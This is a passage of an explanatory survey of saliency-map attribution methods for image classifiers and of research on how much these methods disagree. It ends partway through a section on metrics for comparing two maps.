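# Measuring disagreement among saliency maps: what has been studied and what a standard evaluation would need to measure

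## What a saliency map is and how the main methods make one

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or region of an image, meant to show how much each part mattered to a model's output. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the image. An attribution method computes the scores from a model and an input. Many such methods exist, and they often give different maps for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem.

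The model is typically an image classifier, a neural network that takes pixel values and returns one score for each class it can recognise. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly return 1,000 scores, and a final step called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one. $S_c(x)$ denotes the score of class $c$ on image $x$. Each saliency map concerns one class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

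### The question a map should answer

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives an early statement of the task, which is to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a classifier's score for a given class. It starts with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Even in this simple case, one could also reasonably measure importance by a pixel's contribution to the score, which is its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$. A black pixel with value zero then contributes nothing, however large its weight.

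In a deep network, the score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, and a pixel's "influence" can mean the effect of changing it slightly, the effect of hiding it, or its share of the difference between this image's score and a blank image's score. Each attribution method uses one of these definitions. Reading a map correctly also requires knowing which unit receives a value (a pixel, a cell of a coarse grid, or a superpixel, which is a connected group of similar pixels treated as one), whether the values are signed, and which baseline the method needs. A baseline is a stand-in for missing information, such as a black, blurred or averaged image, against which the method computes importance.

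### Methods that use gradients

**Vanilla gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues approximate the network near the image $x_0$ by a linear function and take its weights, which are the derivatives of the class score:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here $k$ runs over the red, green and blue channels of the pixel at row $i$, column $j$. The method scores pixels using one backward pass through the network and no baseline, and it discards the sign by taking absolute values. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. This differs from how much the pixel contributes to the current class score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises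 from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and the only input receives a score of zero.

**SmoothGrad.** Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and they average the fluctuations out:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

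The SmoothGrad paper found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than about 50 noisy copies changed little. The method again scores individual pixels. It needs no baseline, but the user has to make a similar choice about the noise level. The user also chooses whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value. On ImageNet photographs absolute values gave clearer pictures, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are equally good evidence for "ball".

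**Integrated Gradients.** To get past flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Each pixel gets a signed score, and the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, and they concede that an image of pure noise also qualifies. The choice of baseline visibly affects the map because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black object always scores zero.

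**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small feature maps $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. They average the gradient over each feature map to get its weight, then combine the maps:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

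where $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. For VGG, a widely used network, the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software then stretches over the photograph. The smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture are thus a product of interpolation, and the finest thing the method scores is a cell. Negative values become zero, so evidence against the class disappears. There is no baseline.

### Methods that hide parts of the image

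The other family of methods removes information from the input and measures how the network's output changes, without using the network's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods, for images and other data, in terms of three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the effect.

**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square over the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. With $x_{\setminus p}$ for the image with patch $p$ covered, the score of the patch is the drop

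$$M_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

In one of their examples, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowers the probability of "Pomeranian", and the most probable label becomes "tennis ball" because the picture also contains a ball. The unit scored is a patch, whose size the user picks. The score can be positive or negative, because covering a distracting region can raise the probability. The baseline is the colour used to fill the covered patch.

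**RISE.** Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, at random. They draw 7 × 7 grids of zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, shift them by a random offset, and multiply the image by each resulting mask $m_i$. A pixel's score is the average class probability over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

$$M(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot m_i)\, m_i(\lambda)$$

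where $S_c$ now stands for the probability. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Every pixel gets a value, but the 7 × 7 grid limits the real detail. Hidden pixels fade to zero, so the baseline is black. All scores are positive, and this needs care in reading: a pixel with no effect at all receives the average probability over all masks, not zero, and evidence against the class shows up only as a value below that average.

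**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the image into superpixels. They grey out random subsets, run the classifier on each altered image $z$, and fit a linear model to the results. With $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels remain, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(S_c(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

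with at most $K$ weights different from zero. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more say to altered images that lie close to the original under a distance $D$. The weights are signed, although in their image examples Ribeiro and colleagues display only superpixels that count in favour of a class. Descriptions of the baseline differ: Ribeiro and colleagues write of greyed-out superpixels, while Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LIME as filling a missing superpixel with an average of its neighbours. The unit also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels explains it, because the cue is everywhere.

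**KernelSHAP.** Lundberg and Lee take their scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the $M$ parts of the image, the payoff is the model's output, and each part receives its average effect over all the orders in which the parts could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

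Here $F$ is the set of all parts, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known. The number of subsets doubles with every added part, so on images people normally use superpixels. KernelSHAP avoids computing the full sum by fitting the same kind of linear model as LIME with a different weighting, $\pi(z') = (M-1)\big/\big[\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)\big]$, where $M$ is the total number of parts and $|z'|$ is the number of visible parts. With four superpixels, a mask that leaves one or three visible has weight 1/4, and a mask that leaves two visible has weight 1/8. KernelSHAP therefore weights nearly empty images as heavily as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to nearly complete ones. The scores can be positive or negative, and they sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The baseline is a set of values from the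 data, or their average, rather than a single fixed colour.

| Method | Unit | Sign | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Pixel | None (absolute value) | None |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | Optional | None, but needs a noise level |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Signed | One image, usually black |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a coarse grid | Positive part only | None |
| Occlusion | Patch | Signed | Fill colour, originally grey |
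| RISE | Pixel, from a 7 × 7 grid | None (all positive) | Black |
| LIME | Superpixel | Signed | Grey or local average |
| KernelSHAP | Usually superpixel | Signed | Expected values from data |

### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies three of these methods to a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book, which a VGG network classified as "greyhound" with 35 per cent probability. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The label "greyhound" can't establish whether the Grad-CAM map is wrong, because it describes what is in the photograph and not which pixels the network used. Nobody has a record of those pixels for an ordinary trained network.

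Indirect tests have a related problem. If deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the score, the reason may be that the damaged image resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every test they could think of mixed up errors from the altered images, the model, and the attribution method. Selvaraju and colleagues instead used occlusion maps as the reference, and concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than guided backpropagation, an older technique. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even 0.254 is low agreement, and the conclusion depends on the quality of the occlusion maps, which are themselves saliency maps made with a particular patch size and fill colour.

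Sundararajan and colleagues responded by setting out axioms, properties that any good method should have, and deriving Integrated Gradients from them. The axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley approach gives half to each input. Both answers add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is unique. They give four sets of axioms of their own, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

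*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows more generally that eight methods, including six of those above, all fit a simple linear model to the network. They differ in the set of images they fit it on, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies, and LIME and KernelSHAP use masked ones. Grad-CAM falls outside this scheme, and RISE is not among the eight. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that for any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least the distance between the network and the best simple model. This rules out a map that is best for all purposes, unless the network is as simple as the explanation. The theorem does not predict how far methods differ on everyday photographs,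 because the proof builds the second neighbourhood around an input chosen to make the explanation fail.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Since there is no known correct map to compare against, people judge a saliency map by whether it looks right. This confuses two properties that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A map is plausible to the extent that it matches the region people expect to be important.

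A saliency map can reflect a model's reasoning even when that reasoning looks wrong to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. These are absurd reasons for calling someone a nurse, but they pointed to a real imbalance in the training pictures, where 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the data, accuracy on a test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though the highlights would have no connection to the model's reasoning.

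Human ratings and boxes that people draw around objects cannot measure faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, scoring the map against a box around the car penalises it for correctly marking the road. The evaluation of SmoothGrad had this weakness, because Smilkov and colleagues judged maps partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object.

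Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, not treated as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it is always possible to find a case where it fails. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model.

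### Baseless, ambiguous and contradictory

"This map is bad" can mean several things, and a test that detects one fault may miss another. The three verdicts below are working terms, not established technical ones.

A saliency map is **baseless** if it does not depend on what the model learned, or if it predicts the effect of changing pixels no better than a control map. A control map is made without the model. It can be random noise or the output of an edge detector, which can trace a greyhound's outline convincingly.

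An explanation is **ambiguous** if several maps, or several readings of one map, fit the model's behaviour equally well. For example, the two ways of crediting $\min(x_1, x_2)$ give different maps that fit equally well. A vanilla gradient map can be read in more than one way because it omits the gradient's sign, so a bright pixel doesn't show whether lightening or darkening that pixel would raise the score.

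Two maps are **contradictory** if they measure the same quantity for the same model, input and output, and cannot both be right. For example, two runs of KernelSHAP with the same superpixels and background data might give the same superpixel opposite signs. The exact Shapley value has only one sign, so at least one run must be wrong. The greyhound maps are not contradictory, because the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM measure different quantities.

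In *Why do explanations fail?*, which has the closest published scheme, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) separate failures of the system from failures in how users interpret it, and divide system failures into misleading and contradictory explanations. They call an explanation misleading when the model's prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. This overlaps with "baseless", but a map for a wrong prediction is misleading even if it is faithful, whereas a faithful map is not baseless. Bove and colleagues also regard methods defined by a closed formula, such as Grad-CAM, as faithful by design, because they always compute what the formula specifies. Under the definition of "baseless", the faithfulness of these methods has to be tested, because a correctly computed map can still ignore most of what the network learned.

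Their contradictory class is much wider than the one here. It has three parts:

- *Competing* explanations conflict within themselves, for instance when separate scores for two features hide the fact that the features act jointly.
- *Unstable* explanations come from one method and differ where a user expects them to be alike, as on two similar images or in two runs on the same image.
- *Incompatible* explanations come from different methods, and this is the disagreement problem proper.

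Only some of these cases are contradictions in the narrow sense. Maps from two runs on the same image can contradict each other, but maps of two similar images have different inputs, which the network may really treat differently. Bove and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because explaining a finished model is an underdetermined task. Under the definitions above, such a pair is either ambiguous or not in conflict, and it becomes a contradiction only once someone has shown that both maps are answers to the same question.

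## Why disagreement studies have measured so little on images

The name "disagreement problem" comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024). An early version circulated in 2022, and several later studies of conflicting explanations use its six metrics. The paper covers tables, text and images, but its image experiment was small, and later researchers mostly chose tables and text.

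### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues started by interviewing 25 data scientists, 84 per cent of whom regularly ran into conflicting explanations. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if their most important features differed, or if the same features appeared in a different order. A feature is anything that receives its own score, such as a column of a table, a word, a pixel or a superpixel. Interviewees also counted it as disagreement when a feature had opposite signs, supporting the prediction in one explanation and opposing it in the other. Some also cared about the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

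Krishna and colleagues turned these remarks into six metrics. In the formulas below, $T_a$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in explanation $a$. The rank of feature $f$ is $r_a(f)$, its sign is $s_a(f)$, and $n$ is the number of features compared.

| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | $\lvert T_a \cap T_b \rvert / k$ | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | $\lvert \{f \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(f) = r_b(f)\} \rvert / k$ | 0.33 |
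| Sign agreement | $\lvert \{f \in T_a \cap T_b : s_a(f) = s_b(f)\} \rvert / k$ | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | $\lvert \{f \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(f) = r_b(f),\ s_a(f) = s_b(f)\} \rvert / k$ | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman, no ties) | $1 - \dfrac{6 \sum_f (r_a(f) - r_b(f))^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$ | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of the $\binom{n}{2}$ feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 0.83 |

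The last column uses an invented case in which two methods explain why a model approved a loan. One gives income +0.6, debt −0.4, age +0.2 and savings +0.1. The other gives income −0.5, age +0.3, debt −0.2 and savings +0.1. With $k = 3$, both methods have the same top three features, so feature agreement is perfect. But of those three, only income has the same rank in both, and its signs are opposite, so signed rank agreement is zero. A claim that two methods agree is therefore hard to interpret unless the metric is given.

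### Results on tables and text

Krishna and colleagues used four datasets. COMPAS describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted whether a commercial risk score would be low or high. German Credit describes loan applicants by 20 features. AG News contains news sentences to sort into four categories, and the fourth dataset consists of photographs. They trained four models on COMPAS and German Credit: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They used an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, for the news sentences and a pretrained network for the photographs.

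They compared six attribution methods (15 pairs): LIME, KernelSHAP, vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input. They called a disagreement non-trivial if rank correlation fell below 0.5 or any other metric fell below 0.75.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Vanilla gradient generally agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, so it may grow with model complexity. It was worse on news text than on tables. When Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement and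 signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs.

Some of the difference in scores between tables and text is arithmetic. The COMPAS comparison used the top five of seven features, and any two such sets share at least three members, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71, just under the 0.75 threshold. For the top quarter of the words in a sentence, they would average only about 0.25. This makes raw scores hard to compare across different kinds of data, and the problem is much worse for an image with tens of thousands of pixels.

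### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, with each pair showing two methods' explanations of the same COMPAS prediction. Participants judged how much the two explanations agreed and which one to rely on.

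In 68 per cent of the answers, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict in general, because Krishna and colleagues picked the examples. How they picked them is also unclear. They write in the main text that they chose examples with high disagreement, but in the appendix that they took the data point with the highest rank correlation for each pair, which would favour agreement.

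When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was available and gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time. In 38 per cent of cases they answered "it depends". A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper came out. Another 32 per cent said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23 per cent said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

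None of these common reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. An explanation that fits intuition is plausible, but it may not be faithful to the model. The preference for KernelSHAP may not hold for images, since many participants tied it to tabular data and one thought of SmoothGrad as mainly a method for images.

Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their everyday work, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanations. Seven of them settled these disagreements by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to settle them, and only two used a measure such as faithfulness.

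### The image experiment

For images, Krishna and colleagues used a single model, ResNet-18, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. They label the results "ImageNet" but describe the data as 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, in which people have outlined the objects. LIME and KernelSHAP scored these outlined regions as superpixels, while the four gradient methods scored individual pixels.

Krishna and colleagues applied all six metrics only to LIME against KernelSHAP, and the two agreed closely:

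| Metric | LIME against KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.898 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.930 |
| Feature agreement | 0.954 |
| Rank agreement | 0.848 |
| Sign agreement | 0.922 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.819 |

The image experiment compared gradient methods only by rank correlation over all pixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated, and the other pairs of gradient methods disagreed about as strongly. Neither LIME nor KernelSHAP was compared with any gradient method. The image experiment produced 12 average scores in total, compared with 90 for the neural network on tables, where 15 pairs of methods were each scored on six metrics.

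Krishna and colleagues say they left out the other metrics because a list of top features has no useful meaning when the features are pixels. This is a good reason to drop the four metrics that depend on $k$. ResNet-18 receives 50,176 pixels at the usual input size. If two maps highlight the same dog's ear but their brightest pixels are adjacent rather than identical, their short lists of top pixels don't overlap, and the score is the same as if one map had highlighted the opposite corner of the image. However, the reason doesn't apply to pairwise rank agreement, which needs no $k$, and they don't explain why they left it out for pixels.

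They conclude that disagreement may depend heavily on how finely an image is divided. Their results fit this idea but can't establish it, because the methods being compared changed along with the size of the unit. The strongest evidence is that vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad agreed well on COMPAS but disagreed on pixels. A direct test would add up each method's gradient scores within each outlined region and compare the same methods on those totals.

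The PASCAL VOC outlines probably also contribute to the close match between LIME and KernelSHAP. They mark objects from 20 categories and treat everything else as background, so a photograph may have only two or three regions. Three regions can be shown or hidden in just eight ways, which the 100 altered images that Krishna and colleagues used per photograph would cover many times over. LIME and KernelSHAP would then fit their linear models to almost the same complete data. On news sentences of about 44 words, 500 altered versions cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and the two methods agreed less. This explanation is an inference from the set-up. Krishna and colleagues do suggest that more features leave more room for conflict, although they saw no drastic change between tables with 7 features and tables with 128. A more typical segmentation, with dozens of superpixels per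 image, might give a much lower figure than 0.90.

### The data that other studies chose

Researchers were comparing explanations of text before the disagreement problem had a name. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language network draws on each word, are poor explanations because they correlate weakly with attribution methods. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested whether such a correlation is a fair standard. They used attention and five attribution methods to explain 500 examples from each of five text datasets, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is pairwise rank agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

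The attribution methods hardly agreed with one another either. Their average tau was 0.43 on an LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a more complex transformer network. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, averaged only 0.28. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is a poor test of quality, partly because many different rankings may be equally faithful to one model. If it were a good test, at most one of these methods could be good. They repeated the argument in a longer paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), again using only text.

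Other researchers later applied the six metrics in new fields, but not in vision. According to *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024), Roy and colleagues (2022) compared LIME with SHAP on models that predict software defects. They measured feature, rank and sign agreement, then combined the two explanations into one that favours the features selected by both.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, used all six metrics on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. They trained neural networks both to be accurate and to make vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede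 that most data scientists would be unlikely to use such networks on tabular data. Neural networks are the normal choice for images, so the type of model does not explain why they used tables.

Aswani and Shetty studied models that summarise news articles. They compared LIME, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and attention on 500 articles from each of two datasets, with sentences as features, and used four of the six metrics. Agreement improved when they split each article into groups of related sentences and explained each group separately. But two random rankings also overlap more at the same $k$ when there are fewer sentences to rank, so part of this improvement may again be an arithmetic effect.

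Even research on the causes of disagreement has tended to use tabular data. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that attribution methods became known for their heat maps of images, but its simulations use tabular data, for which the researchers can specify the process that generated each value. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which examines conflicts between tests of explanations, also uses tabular classification. Image studies did appear in 2025 and 2026, including *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which covers flood detection in radar images.

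### Causes of the gap

No one appears to have surveyed researchers on why they avoided images. One cause is documented, because Krishna and colleagues give it as the reason for their own design. The other causes are inferences from how the studies were designed.

The documented cause is that saliency methods score different units of an image, which led Krishna and colleagues to split their image experiment in two. Grad-CAM, which some of their participants reported using, would have added a third unit, the cell of a coarse grid. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the first step in investigating any disagreement includes checking that both methods use the same units and explain the same model output.

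Researchers can convert scores from one unit to another, such as from pixels to regions, but on images the result depends on how they do it. Suppose a small region has 100 pixels with a score of 0.2 each, and a large region has 1,000 pixels with a score of 0.05 each. Adding up the scores makes the large region more important (50 against 20), while averaging them makes the small one more important. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out within a region.

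Text is easier to divide into units than images are. Aswani and Shetty combined the scores of words and word fragments into scores for sentences, so that all four methods ranked the same list. They split the text at full stops, and their main difficulty was to avoid splitting it at the dots in initials, web addresses and decimal numbers. A photograph has no such markers, so its regions depend on the segmentation software and its settings, or on people who draw outlines by hand.

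The lack of signs in some saliency maps may also have been an obstacle, but the evidence is indirect. Two of the six metrics compare signs, and RISE, Grad-CAM and the usual vanilla gradient maps don't have them. Sign agreement between Grad-CAM and LIME would therefore be undefined or trivial.

Unsigned scores can't explain the gaps in the experiment by Krishna and colleagues, because all six of their methods can produce signed scores. The problem may have mattered more for Aswani and Shetty, who left out only the two metrics that use signs. One of their four methods was attention, whose weights are never negative, though they don't give this as their reason for leaving those metrics out.

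Another likely cause is that the metrics came from interviews, though the evidence for this is mixed. The interview example that Krishna and colleagues report, salary and credit score, is tabular, and they chose COMPAS for the user study because its seven features are easy to understand. The metrics suit a short list of named features and ignore where a feature lies, which matters a great deal for a pixel but not for salary. However, 11 of the 19 respondents in the user study applied explanations to images, compared with 16 who applied them to tables and 6 to text. Practitioners might have described disagreement differently, perhaps in terms of places and shapes, if the interviewers had shown them pairs of saliency maps, but Krishna and colleagues report no such exercise.

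The remaining cause is that computer vision researchers, who had long compared saliency methods, usually wanted to find the best one, so they scored and ranked them. For example, in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested seven methods on two networks and two photograph collections to help users choose a method. They measured faithfulness, stability, location and other properties, and no method was best on every measure. On faithfulness, Grad-CAM and RISE were roughly tied for first, and vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients were roughly tied for last.

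Two methods with similar scores can produce different maps. Li and colleagues observed that RISE highlighted much the same regions as Grad-CAM but added diffuse noise in the background. Both methods did well when they checked only whether the brightest pixel fell on the object, but when they measured how much of the highlighted area fell on the object, RISE came last while Grad-CAM still did well. The ranking on faithfulness alone does not show this difference, and the study does not report how much any two methods' maps differ.

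To test whether a method responds to the class it is explaining, Li and colleagues computed the correlation between its maps for the most likely and least likely classes. The same calculation on maps from two different methods would have measured disagreement, but they did not include it. A lack of resources is unlikely to be the reason, since they built a set of more than 2.6 million training images for another test. Computing time did limit that test, though. They left out Occlusion and RISE because methods that run the network again for every altered image were too slow for a large collection.

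The pattern is similar in medical imaging. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays and found that all seven performed significantly worse than the radiologists. That result doesn't show whether the methods erred in the same places, which a study of disagreement would measure.

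Vision researchers sometimes compared maps directly. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, correlated Grad-CAM with occlusion maps. But they treated the occlusion maps as the standard and the correlation as a mark of quality, a practice that Neely and colleagues later criticised for text. Vision researchers' habit of ranking methods by score is well documented, but it is an inference that this habit kept them from measuring disagreement. One study from 2020, however thorough, can't show how much of the gap the habit explains.

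## How to measure whether two maps agree

Two saliency maps need the same unit, the same treatment of negative scores and the same scale before they can be compared. Many researchers then reduce each map to a mask of its highest-scoring parts before measuring agreement. Each of these steps can change the result. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a disagreement is informative only if both methods share a baseline, a way of altering the image and a definition of the quantity they measure.

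### Choosing a common unit

When two maps use units of different sizes, the finer map can be converted to the coarser units before comparison, because converting the coarser map to finer units adds no information. On a ResNet, for example, Grad-CAM usually produces only a 7 × 7 grid, so comparing it with a pixel-based method is more meaningful on that grid.

*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) uses square patches of 14 × 14 pixels and gives each patch the average absolute score of its pixels. The patches are the same for every method and image but, unlike superpixels, they cut across visible edges.

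Object parts are the easiest unit for people to interpret. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025), a summary of a doctoral project, describes a test on a model that classified photographs of newborn babies by whether they were in pain. Pirie compared Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with heat maps of human attention, using regions such as the nose, the mouth and the space between the eyebrows. Agreement was higher by region than by pixel, but Pirie gives no figures. Some of the increase would occur by chance, because two methods that each pick one of five regions at random will match a fifth of the time.

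### Signs, scale and thresholds

Suppose half the pixels in a region score +0.5 and the other half −0.5. Xu and colleagues drop the signs before averaging, so the region scores 0.5. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages first and then takes the absolute value, so the same region scores zero. Averaging first therefore gives low scores to regions whose pixels have strong but opposing effects on the prediction, which Xu and colleagues' method would score highly.

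If only one map has signed scores, as with LIME and Grad-CAM, a reasonable option is to set LIME's negative scores to zero, since Grad-CAM already does this. If both have signed scores, dropping the signs would count the maps as agreeing on a region that supports the class in one and opposes it in the other. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), which compares maps from two models that make the same prediction, therefore checks signs separately. It excludes a method if more than 15 per cent of the signs differ, and computes Kendall's tau on the positive pixels for the remaining methods.

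The next choice is how to scale the scores. Min-max scaling subtracts a map's lowest score and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. One extreme pixel can distort the result. If the lowest score is zero and one pixel scores ten times as high as any other, all the others end up at 0.1 or less. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they ignore magnitudes. Cosine similarity also ignores overall scale, but *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* rejects it because random vectors with many entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, which gives a score near zero. With unsigned maps, unrelated maps can instead score high. Two maps filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

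Many measures also need a threshold that turns each map into a mask. Keeping a fixed share of pixels, such as the top quarter, gives every mask the same area, which hides whether the original map was concentrated or diffuse. Setting the threshold at the map's mean plus one standard deviation lets the area vary. Both rules discard weaker highlights. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) notes that scores based on thresholded masks can ignore real signals from objects other than the main one.

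### Formulas and their blind spots

**Intersection over union** divides the area that two masks $A$ and $B$ share by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 to 1 and, like feature agreement, ignores how far apart the highlights are. It also falls when the masks differ in size. If one mask covers 2 per cent of an image and lies entirely inside another that covers 20 per cent, the score is only 0.10.

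**Structural similarity** (SSIM) comes from research on image quality, where engineers use it to compare a compressed photograph with the original. A small window slides over both maps, and at each position the formula compares the average scores $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:
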